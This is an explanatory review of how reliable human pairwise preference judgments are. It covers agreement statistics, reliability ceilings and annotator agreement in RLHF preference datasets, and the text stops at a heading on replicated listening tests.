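# Reliability and replicability of human pairwise preference judgments

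## Pairwise judgments and the measures of their reliability

A pairwise judgment is one person's answer about which of two items is better. People collect these judgments to assess qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how natural a voice sounds or how helpful a piece of advice is. In some tests the rater may also answer "no difference", but in a forced-choice test the rater must pick one of the two items.

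A company that makes synthetic voices might play listeners the same sentence from its old and new systems, and release the new one if enough of them prefer it. A drinks manufacturer might serve people two unmarked cups, one made with the current recipe and one with a cheaper recipe, to decide whether it can switch without losing customers. A firm that trains a chatbot shows raters a question with two answers and asks which answer is better. It uses their choices partly to decide between versions of the chatbot and partly as training data, so the choices also affect the chatbot's answers to questions the raters never saw.

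An alternative to comparing pairs is to ask for a mark, say from 1 to 5, for each item separately. The main reason against this, given by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, is that people use a scale differently from one another, and the same person may use it differently on another day. Their example is a popular set of image-quality ratings that came from seven separate sessions. The sessions' scales did not match, and the researchers had to run eight more experiments to align them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, also found large differences between people. One annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Agreement was somewhat better when annotators compared pairs. The correlation between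 one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with marks. However, a choice between two items does not record how much better the winner was.

### Four questions about one result

Suppose that 100 listeners compare two voices and 62 choose the first. Whether that result is "reliable" could mean any of four things.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer about the same pair. Test-retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer about the same pair on a second occasion. Replication means that the whole test gives the same result when someone runs it again, usually with new raters. Validity means that the answers measure what the test is meant to measure, which no amount of agreement can establish.

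Judgments can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. Two people with firm and opposite tastes in drinks will each give the same answer every time but never agree with each other. With the voices, if the public really splits 62 to 38, two listeners picked at random agree only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The test would still replicate very well, because a majority of a new sample of 100 listeners would favour the first voice about 99 times in 100.

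Pairwise judgments can be reliable without being valid. Raters tend to prefer longer chatbot answers, a bias that *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists among the known problems of preference data. If every rater always picked the longer answer, they would agree with one another, repeat their own choices and produce the same result in each replication, but their judgments would measure only length.

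### From choices to scores

To turn a collection of choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden score s, and the chance that A wins against B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of about 1.1 gives the higher-scoring item a 75% chance, and a difference of about 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone replaces σ with the cumulative form of a bell curve. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the choice between the two models a matter of preference. They use Thurstone's and define one unit as the score difference at which 75% of observers choose one item over the other.

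The model requires some disagreement among the judgments. If everybody picks A, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the data cannot show whether A is somewhat better or vastly better. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore advise experimenters to compare items that observers will sometimes confuse. The model also places all items on a single line. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Real preferences are sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, for instance when a different quality decides each comparison.

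A reward model is a model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number, r, as the score of that answer. Its developers fit it to preference labels by making the recorded choices as probable as they can under Bradley-Terry. In practice they minimise this quantity, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the preferred answer's. Once the reward model is fitted, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well on it. When several people have judged the same pair, developers can use the share who preferred each answer to fit the model. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. They fitted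 their model to the share of designers who preferred each image, with more weight on pairs where the designers agreed.

If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the loss in this procedure is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.6, which means a gap of about 0.4 between the scores. That is sensible if A is slightly better and raters make mistakes. The gap would also be about 0.4 if A were the shorter answer and 60% of raters wanted short answers while 40% firmly wanted long ones, but then it would not describe any rater's preference.

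### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters gave the same answer. With more than two raters, the usual figure is the average over all pairs of raters, which can hide large differences between them. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Average agreement is 73%, but it rises to 88% when one obstetrician, who called far more traces abnormal than the rest, is excluded.

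Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so 60% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected measures rescale the raw figure so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best known is kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. When there are two possible answers and raters use each equally often, p_e is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to κ = 2p_o − 1. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Published figures follow this rule closely when the labels are balanced. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428,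 which equals 2 × 0.714 − 1.

Labels aren't always balanced, and versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, so a rater who says "abnormal" 60% of the time is assumed to say it 60% of the time when choosing at random. For pairwise judgments, this makes kappa depend on how the two options are labeled. If "A" always stands for a company's new system, and two raters each choose A 80% of the time and agree on 75% of pairs, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is only 0.22. If the labels are instead swapped at random, so that A is the new system in half the pairs, the raters' choices between the systems stay the same, but chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.5. The labeling determines whether a shared preference for the new system counts toward chance agreement, so readers who compare kappas between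 studies need to know how each study assigned its labels.

The way answers are labelled can also remove measured agreement. Broukhim and colleagues counterbalanced the order of two chatbot answers, but computed one of their statistics on the raw labels, where "A" meant whichever answer came first. Two raters who liked the same answer would often have recorded opposite letters. The result was close to zero (0.010 for spoken answers and 0.031 for written ones), as they point out.

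That statistic was Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, writes in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the values were unrelated to the items. In one of his examples, two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, but fourteen of their twenty labels are 0, so they would often agree by chance, and alpha is 0.095. For two raters and many items, alpha and kappa barely differ. Alpha's advantage is that it allows for any number of raters and for missing answers, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, "A is better" against "no difference" can weigh less than "A is better" against "B is better".

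By a common convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is high and anything under 0.67 is poor. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, applies this convention. When there are two equally common labels, an alpha of 0.67 requires raters to agree about 83% of the time, and many preference datasets fall well short of that. The convention suits tasks that have right answers, such as coding the content of a text, but it's not obvious that two people's tastes should have to agree that closely.

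All these figures describe people within one test. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) extends kappa to two runs of the same test by comparing each answer in one run only with the answers in the other. Raters might agree closely within each run but poorly between runs, and an ordinary kappa from either run would not show this.

### One rater and many

For ratings on a scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In a rating study the variance of interest is the part that comes from real differences between the items:

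ICC(1) = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

The ICC has several versions, which differ mainly in whether a rater who is consistently harsher than the others adds to the error. This matters less for a preference between two items, since a harsh rater marks both down. According to Vanbelle and colleagues, Cohen's kappa on binary labels is very close to an ICC when there are more than about 20 items. A kappa of 0.5 therefore roughly means that half the variation in the labels comes from the items and half from the raters and error.

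ICC(1) concerns a single rating. If k people rate each item and their errors are independent, then averaging leaves the variance between items as it was and divides the error variance by k. A little algebra gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the mean:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Averaging several raters' scores can make them much more reliable. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants either read or listened to chatbot answers and rated them on a slider from 1 to 100. For spoken answers, the ICC was 0.312 for one rater and 0.806 for the mean of about nine raters. For written answers, the figures were 0.241 and 0.738. The labels for such values are again a matter of convention. On the scale of Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses, 0.806 is "good" and anything under 0.5 is "poor".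 On the scale used in the pharmacists' study, 0.806 would be "excellent".

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman-Brown formula against actual replications. They took a well-known set of 353 word pairs, each rated by 13 people for similarity of meaning, and had new raters repeat the whole exercise twice. In the original data, the ICC was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the mean of 13. Between the two new runs, alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means of 13. The formula predicted this rise well from just two ratings per item. They conclude that anyone who uses averaged ratings should report the reliability of the averages as well as that of single raters. This seems right, because the single-rater figure alone makes the averaged data look less reliable than they are.

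The formula applies to means. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on binary labels, so for those one has to rerun the test or resample the votes. More importantly, averaging removes only errors that raters don't share. If all raters favor longer answers, the average of nine ratings will still contain that bias, and will estimate it more precisely than a single rating would.

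### The reliability ceiling

Unreliable labels limit how well any model can score against them. A long-established rule says that even a perfect predictor of the true values can't correlate with noisy ratings at more than the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this rule to ratings of how safe a street looks. A single person's rating had an estimated reliability of 0.138, so a perfect model would correlate with it at about 0.37.

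Pairwise labels have a similar limit, the reliability ceiling: the highest rate at which any predictor could match single human judgments. Suppose that on every pair each rater independently picks the majority side with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick the majority side, which has probability q², or if both pick the minority side, which has probability (1 − q)². So

p = q² + (1 − q)², and therefore q = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

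The best possible predictor of one person's answer always names the majority side, and it is right with probability q. If two raters agree 63% of the time, q is about 0.755, and if they agree 73% of the time, q is about 0.84. Broukhim and colleagues cite both agreement rates from earlier studies of chatbot answers and text summaries. The predictor's accuracy, q, is higher than the agreement rate because a second rater sometimes picks the minority side, which the best predictor never does.

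*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and concludes that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap. By the formula, however, the ceiling could be as high as 83%. If so, the model is still 17 points below it, and much of the remaining error might come from the model itself.

The derivation assumed that all pairs are equally hard, in which case 75% agreement between two raters gives a ceiling of about 85% on a predictor's accuracy. The ceiling can be lower if some pairs are harder than others. For example, if everyone agrees on half of the pairs and chooses at random on the other half, two raters agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest, or 75% in total. A perfect predictor also gets all of the clear pairs and half of the rest right, so the ceiling is 75% as well.

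| | Half unanimous, half coin flips | All pairs equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 75% | 75% |
| Kappa (balanced labels) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliability ceiling | 75% | 85% |
| Five raters split 5–0 | 53% | 45% |
| Five raters split 4–1 | 16% | 39% |
| Five raters split 3–2 | 31% | 16% |

These two cases are the extremes. If the majority's share on a given pair is ½ + d, agreement on that pair is ½ + 2d² and the ceiling is ½ + d. For a fixed average of d², the average of d is largest when d is the same for every pair and smallest when every d is either 0 or ½. The ceiling over all pairs therefore lies between the raw agreement p and (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2.

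Five answers per pair can show where in that range a dataset falls, as the lower rows of the table suggest, but two can't. The five designers in each panel of the TASTE study split 5–0 on 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%, so two designers agreed 58% of the time on average. At that level of agreement, equally hard pairs would give 16%, 39% and 45%, while a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips would give about 20%, 27% and 53%. The observed splits are much closer to those for equally hard pairs, so the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is probably just under 70%.

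Zhu and colleagues report a single-rater ceiling of 0.741, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, their formula calculates the share of all five designers who side with the majority, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would score 0.6875 on this measure, though they give 0.625. Leaving out the designer's own vote and counting ties as half gives about 0.60 for the same splits. Their trained model's accuracy of 0.611 is well below the reported ceiling, but roughly level with a single designer's accuracy when it is calculated this way.

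Larger panels reduce this problem without removing it. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports how often individual listeners sided with the majority on pairs where the majority was clear. They did so 88.7% of the time for a set of voices with many audible flaws, 83.6% for a second set and 76.4% for modern commercial voices. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. Fifteen listeners choosing at random would side with their own majority 60% of the time, or 70% on pairs where at least ten of them agreed. When the researchers split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, so one panel's majority would be almost no help in predicting another's.

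### Why people disagree

Even a full record of the splits doesn't show why raters disagreed. A 3–2 vote may come from raters who share a weak preference and apply it inconsistently, or from two camps with firm, opposing preferences. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by looking for cycles in the majority vote, where design A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random voting would produce at least one cycle among four designs 21% of the time. The study found rates of 6% to 15% and concluded that the designers were not in opposing camps. However, low rates don't rule out two camps. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share another, the three win every vote and no cycle can arise. The low rates are evidence against random voting or a panel divided into several camps.

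Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the difficulty is general. When forced choices on a pair split 50–50, all the raters may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one item and half the other, or nobody may see a difference and everyone may be guessing because the format requires a choice. Anonymous forced-choice labels look the same in all three cases, however many are collected, because they determine only the average preference.

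Asking the same people twice helps separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency within each person. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between people, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, equals half the variance in people's lasting preferences (on a scale where always choosing one item is +1 and always choosing the other is −1). If people split evenly into two camps that never change their answers, they disagree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 0% of the time. Both rates are 50% if people waver evenly between the items or guess because they see no difference. Distinguishing wavering from guessing requires including "no difference" as an answer option.

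The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their taste is fixed, and that people who see no difference choose each item equally often. The paper's experiments use only artificial data built to satisfy both assumptions. A real rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make a guess look like a lasting taste.

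## How often raters agree when they compare AI outputs

When two people compare a pair of AI-written texts, they usually choose the same one 60% to 77% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so this range runs from a fifth of the way to a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The rate depends heavily on how close the two texts are in quality and on how the researchers chose and trained their raters. Some of the most cited figures measure something other than agreement between two ordinary raters.

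### The early figures

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers at OpenAI paid labelers to choose the best of four texts. They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but those made it hard to judge how well a labeler was doing. They estimated that a labeler made the same choice as a researcher 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries. Random choice would give 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.47, equivalent to 73% agreement on a choice between two texts. The labelers' 44% and 38% are equivalent to 63% and 59%.

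For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI supervised its labelers much more closely. New labelers went through paid training that showed them which summaries the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and later fired the weakest performers. Labelers used a nine-point scale to record both their choice and their confidence in it. When measuring agreement, the researchers ignored confidence and excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

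The "73 to 77%" agreement that later papers cite for summaries comes from this study. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), both on summaries from a single model. These ranges overlap, so labelers may not really have agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Labelers agreed with other labelers 72% of the time in the training data and 73% in the main evaluation.

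Agreement rates varied a lot with the difficulty of the pair. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were highly random samples from one model, and about 80% when a person had written one of the summaries. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. A team could therefore change its agreement rate by about 15 points just by pairing different texts.

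OpenAI also took the majority choice of three labelers on the pairs that had enough labels, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the pairs were equally hard, the majority vote should have raised agreement to about 78%. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it should have brought no gain, because three random choices predict a fourth no better than one does. The pairs were probably close to equally hard, in which case a perfect predictor of single labels could have been right about 83% of the time, well above the raw 72% agreement.

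OpenAI later used human comparisons to help train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the instructions for the final evaluations allowed ties. A ranking of nine answers supplies 36 pairs, but it can't reveal cycles, in which a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as separate choices would. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had selected them partly because their rankings matched the researchers' own, with 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. A second group, which took no screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. These figures give no sign that screening raised agreement, although the two groups may have ranked different answers.

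*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, in Anthropic's early preference data, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. Broukhim and colleagues list this figure beside the 73 to 77% for summaries, as a rate of agreement between raters. The figure does not show how often crowdworkers agreed with each other, and that rate could easily differ.

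There were good reasons to expect low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The crowdworkers judged answers in conversations they had started, so they knew what they had wanted, while the researchers had to guess. Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for their agreement with others, and largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. In much of the data, both answers came from the same model, and OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on their hardest pairs of that sort. However, Anthropic left out every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference, which should have raised agreement because those are presumably the comparisons people disagree about most.

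### Collections since 2023

Some later teams got higher agreement by asking narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference instead, agreement was only 61.7%. This makes sense because two people can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, but disagree about which matters more.

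*RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, also collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its student annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. Before choosing, they read a list of features relevant to the prompt and picked the five most important, which may have made their standards more alike. In *Safe RLHF*, by contrast, agreement was slightly lower on harmlessness than on helpfulness. The difference probably comes from the prompts and answers, since it is easier to choose between a recipe for poison and a refusal than between two cautious answers to a borderline question.

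Some agreement figures aren't directly comparable with these because they follow a different counting rule. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data for chatbots, had two annotators compare each of 119 pairs of answers and reported an agreement of 0.72. The researchers merged "clearly better" with "slightly better" and gave half a point when only one annotator chose a tie, so 0.72 isn't the share of pairs on which the annotators gave the same answer. Agreement was 0.84 on the simpler question of whether a single answer was acceptable.

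In *HREF* (2024), four native English speakers with university degrees judged each pair, and the researchers compared each person with the other three. Agreement averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. If each person was compared with the majority vote of the other three, this figure overstates how often two individuals agree, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's judgment. Assuming no ties and equally hard pairs, 67% agreement with a majority of three corresponds to only about 62% between two individuals.

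| Collection | People compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (best of four) | Researcher and labeler | 38–44% | 0.17–0.25 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two labelers | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two screened labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
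| | Two unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| | Two crowdworkers, helpfulness | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| | Two crowdworkers, safety | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *RMB* | Two students, helpfulness | 70% | 0.40 |
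| | Two students, harmlessness | 86% | 0.72 |

The kappas in the table assume that raters used each option equally often, and they ignore ties.

Agreement rates haven't clearly risen over the years, and experts don't always agree at high rates. In one 2026 study, experts who compared AI-written research reports agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors had in 2020. In another, professional designers who compared AI-generated designs agreed only 58% of the time. People may disagree more about images than about texts, but it could equally be that the designs were close in quality, as OpenAI's hardest summaries were.

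### Reading an answer and hearing it

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether people judge a chatbot's answer differently when they hear it than when they read it. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 chatbots, and used a synthetic voice to turn the answers into speech. A quarter of the prompts had answers of very different lengths. The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States, assigned each at random to reading or listening, and excluded the 12 who preferred a nonsensical answer in an attention check. Participants judged up to 20 prompts each, so about nine people in each group rated every answer. Both groups received the two answers one after the other, in varying order. They rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 and then chose A, B or a tie.

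The ICCs given earlier for one rater were 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the mean of about nine raters, they were 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. The difference between text and audio could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 for one rater). The values depend on the prompts. When the researchers recalculated the single-rater ICC for text on two subsets of 30 prompts, they got 0.15 and 0.09.

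Ratings were about as noisy for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which assesses how well chatbots support people's control over their own decisions. In that study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. The average alpha between one rater and the mean of the others was 0.32.

These figures concern ratings of single answers, so they don't measure the reliability of a choice between two. If half the prompts were easy questions that both chatbots answered well, and half were hard ones that both answered badly, raters would give high marks to the first half and low marks to the second, and the ICC would be high. Yet the ratings might contain no information about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, the ICC covers all 200 answers, so differences between prompts raise it even though they can't affect any choice.

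The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the choices themselves. Alpha was near zero when they treated A, B and tie as unrelated labels, partly because, as explained earlier, the letters followed the order of the answers. When they took the order into account and treated a tie as halfway between the two preferences, alpha was 0.22 for text and 0.16 for audio, which is low but clearly above zero. Audio had a higher ICC and a lower alpha than text, but neither difference was statistically significant.

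Order affected the ratings as well as the labels. Participants rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, with no significant difference between readers and listeners. This effect is small compared with the average gap between the two answers when someone chose a winner, which was 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners, but it could still change the result for close pairs. Varying the order removes the bias from the average but adds disagreement between individuals, because two people with identical tastes may have received the answers in opposite orders.

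In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners seemed to prefer different answers. The two groups gave the higher mean rating to the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. The researchers conclude that preferences collected from readers may not be suitable for training systems that speak.

The 53% match between readers and listeners doesn't by itself show that hearing an answer changes which one people prefer, because two groups of readers, or two groups of listeners, might not have matched much more often. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group at random and compared the halves. Two halves of the readers chose the same winner 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners 56%. Larger groups give more consistent results, and by a rough calculation (treating the differences in ratings as normally distributed) two full groups would match on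 about 60% of prompts. If the true rate were 60%, chance could explain 53 matches on 100 prompts. The true rate might be somewhat higher, because ratings were less reliable on those 30 prompts than on the full set.

The study has better evidence for such a change. In a statistical model of the individual ratings, the effect of listening varied between prompts by more than noise would explain, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The largest reversal came from a request for "an interesting fact about fishes". Readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one (82 against 48 points), while listeners preferred the answer with one (91 against 58), and one listener complained that the longer answer had gone off course. Readers and listeners also picked different winners more often for prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn of the conversation (68%)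 than for self-contained prompts (35%). So the way people receive an answer probably matters for some prompts, but nine ratings per answer barely identify a winner, so it is hard to say how many.

A single rater picked the same winner as the full group about 60% of the time. But the group's result includes that rater's own vote, as it did for the designers in the TASTE study, and with nine raters this overlap alone could produce a match of up to 61%.

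### Why annotators diverge

Low agreement can come from carelessness or from people wanting different things, and these are different problems. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which was the cause by examining pairs that had divided annotators in two existing datasets. Both datasets had previously been available only with combined labels, which hide the individual answers.

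MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each pair, either rating one answer slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. These annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two directly. Zhang and colleagues then converted the difference in scores into a preference, with one point meaning slightly better and two or more meaning significantly better.

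Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers on the five-step scale. If one rater calls A "significantly better" and another calls B "significantly better", the penalty is 16 times that for answers one step apart. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which is low, especially for a measure that penalizes small disagreements so lightly.

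A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they had all chosen either a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Stronger conflicts, in which each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

The share of pairs that divide a panel depends on the panel's size, because each extra person might dissent. If each annotator in a forced choice independently picked the less popular answer 10% of the time, three annotators would split on 27% of pairs, four on 34% and five on 41%. A modest rate of careless mistakes could therefore produce a large share of divided pairs. Mistakes at that rate can't be the whole explanation here, since they would leave kappa at about 0.64.

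The paper next lists ten causes of divergence, identified by reading samples of diverging pairs. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages for each dataset add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What the annotators seem to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
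| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Task underspecification | What a vague request means | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Refusing because of a safety concern | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because of what a chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

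The most common cause of disagreement was verbosity. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Raters as a group tend to favor longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. Vague requests also caused disagreement. In their example, a HelpSteer2 user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. One answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt, both reasonable readings of the request. Disputes about safety and ways of refusing appeared only in MultiPref, perhaps because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers.

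### Taste or error

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, and they conclude from this that most reflect individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. If they are right, collecting more labels or hiring more careful annotators won't remove the disagreement.

 The evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest, though.

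The list has no entry for annotators' mistakes. Its "errors" are errors in the chatbots' answers. If an annotator disagreed with the others because they misread the question, skimmed the second answer or guessed, an author reading the pair later would look for a cause in the texts and nearly always find one, since almost any two answers differ in length or layout. The authors applied the list only to pairs that had divided annotators. If differences in length were just as common in pairs on which everyone agreed, length would not explain the disagreement.

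Some of the listed causes could also reflect mistakes. False statements or broken output played a part in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and an annotator may have preferred an answer because they overlooked a false statement in it. An annotator may also have no firm view between two equally good answers that differ only in style, such as format, and choose differently on another day. No annotator judged a pair twice, so the data don't measure how often this happened.

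The causes are also human judgments, and their reliability is limited. When three of the authors independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. An alpha that gives credit for partly overlapping lists was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. By the usual convention, an alpha of 0.68 is barely acceptable and 0.62 is poor.

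A small experiment gives the taste explanation some independent support. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare 23 pairs of answers, 21 of them chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. The seven people agreed on the better answer 62% of the time, but 92% of the time when they compared the answers on a single attribute, such as specificity. They seem to have mostly seen the same differences but weighted them differently. This also fits the drop in agreement that *Safe RLHF* found when crowdworkers had to combine helpfulness and safety into one preference.

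The experiment covered only 55 comparisons of attributes, and agreement may be much lower on attributes that take work to check. When two AI judges in the same study chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate. If people are similar, much of their disagreement about factual answers comes from someone being wrong. The weight a person gives each attribute can also change, so someone who cares more about detail today might care more about brevity next week.

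OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, which suggests that disagreement comes from error, or at least from views that people give up easily. Firm differences in taste shouldn't disappear after a conversation. But the researchers were colleagues trying to settle on one standard for a fairly well-defined task. People who want different lengths of advice about necklaces may have no reason to converge.

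A better design would build on the repeated judgments described earlier by having the same annotators judge the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order reversed and "no difference" as an option. If annotators disagreed with each other much more often than with their own earlier judgments, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between people.

An annotator who can't spot a false statement may miss it both times, so repeating the comparison would not be enough to tell an oversight from a stable preference. The second round could therefore give a random half of the annotators a note that points out any factual errors in the two answers. If these annotators change their choices more often than the others, the difference estimates how many of the original choices were due to missed errors.

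Researchers could run a first test without collecting new judgments. MultiPref's annotators judged about 225 pairs each, so researchers could check whether annotators who favored shorter answers in one half of their pairs also favored them in the other half. A strong correlation would be good evidence that length preference is a lasting trait of the annotator. If there were no correlation, verbosity would be a poor explanation for why annotators disagree, even if it often appears in the pairs they disagree on.

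## Listening tests that were run again

Most of the agreement figures so far come from studies that ran once. They measure how often people differ, but a company choosing between two voices mostly needs to know whether a new test would produce the same winner. Speech researchers have checked this by rerunning old listening tests.

These tests come in two main formats. In an AB test, a listener compares two recordings, usually of the same sentence spoken by two systems. In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, a listener hears one recording at a time and rates it, typically from 1 to 5, and the system's MOS is the average of those ratings. Researchers can compare two systems by subtracting one MOS from the other, but the two scores may come from different listeners in different months.

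### Google's replication

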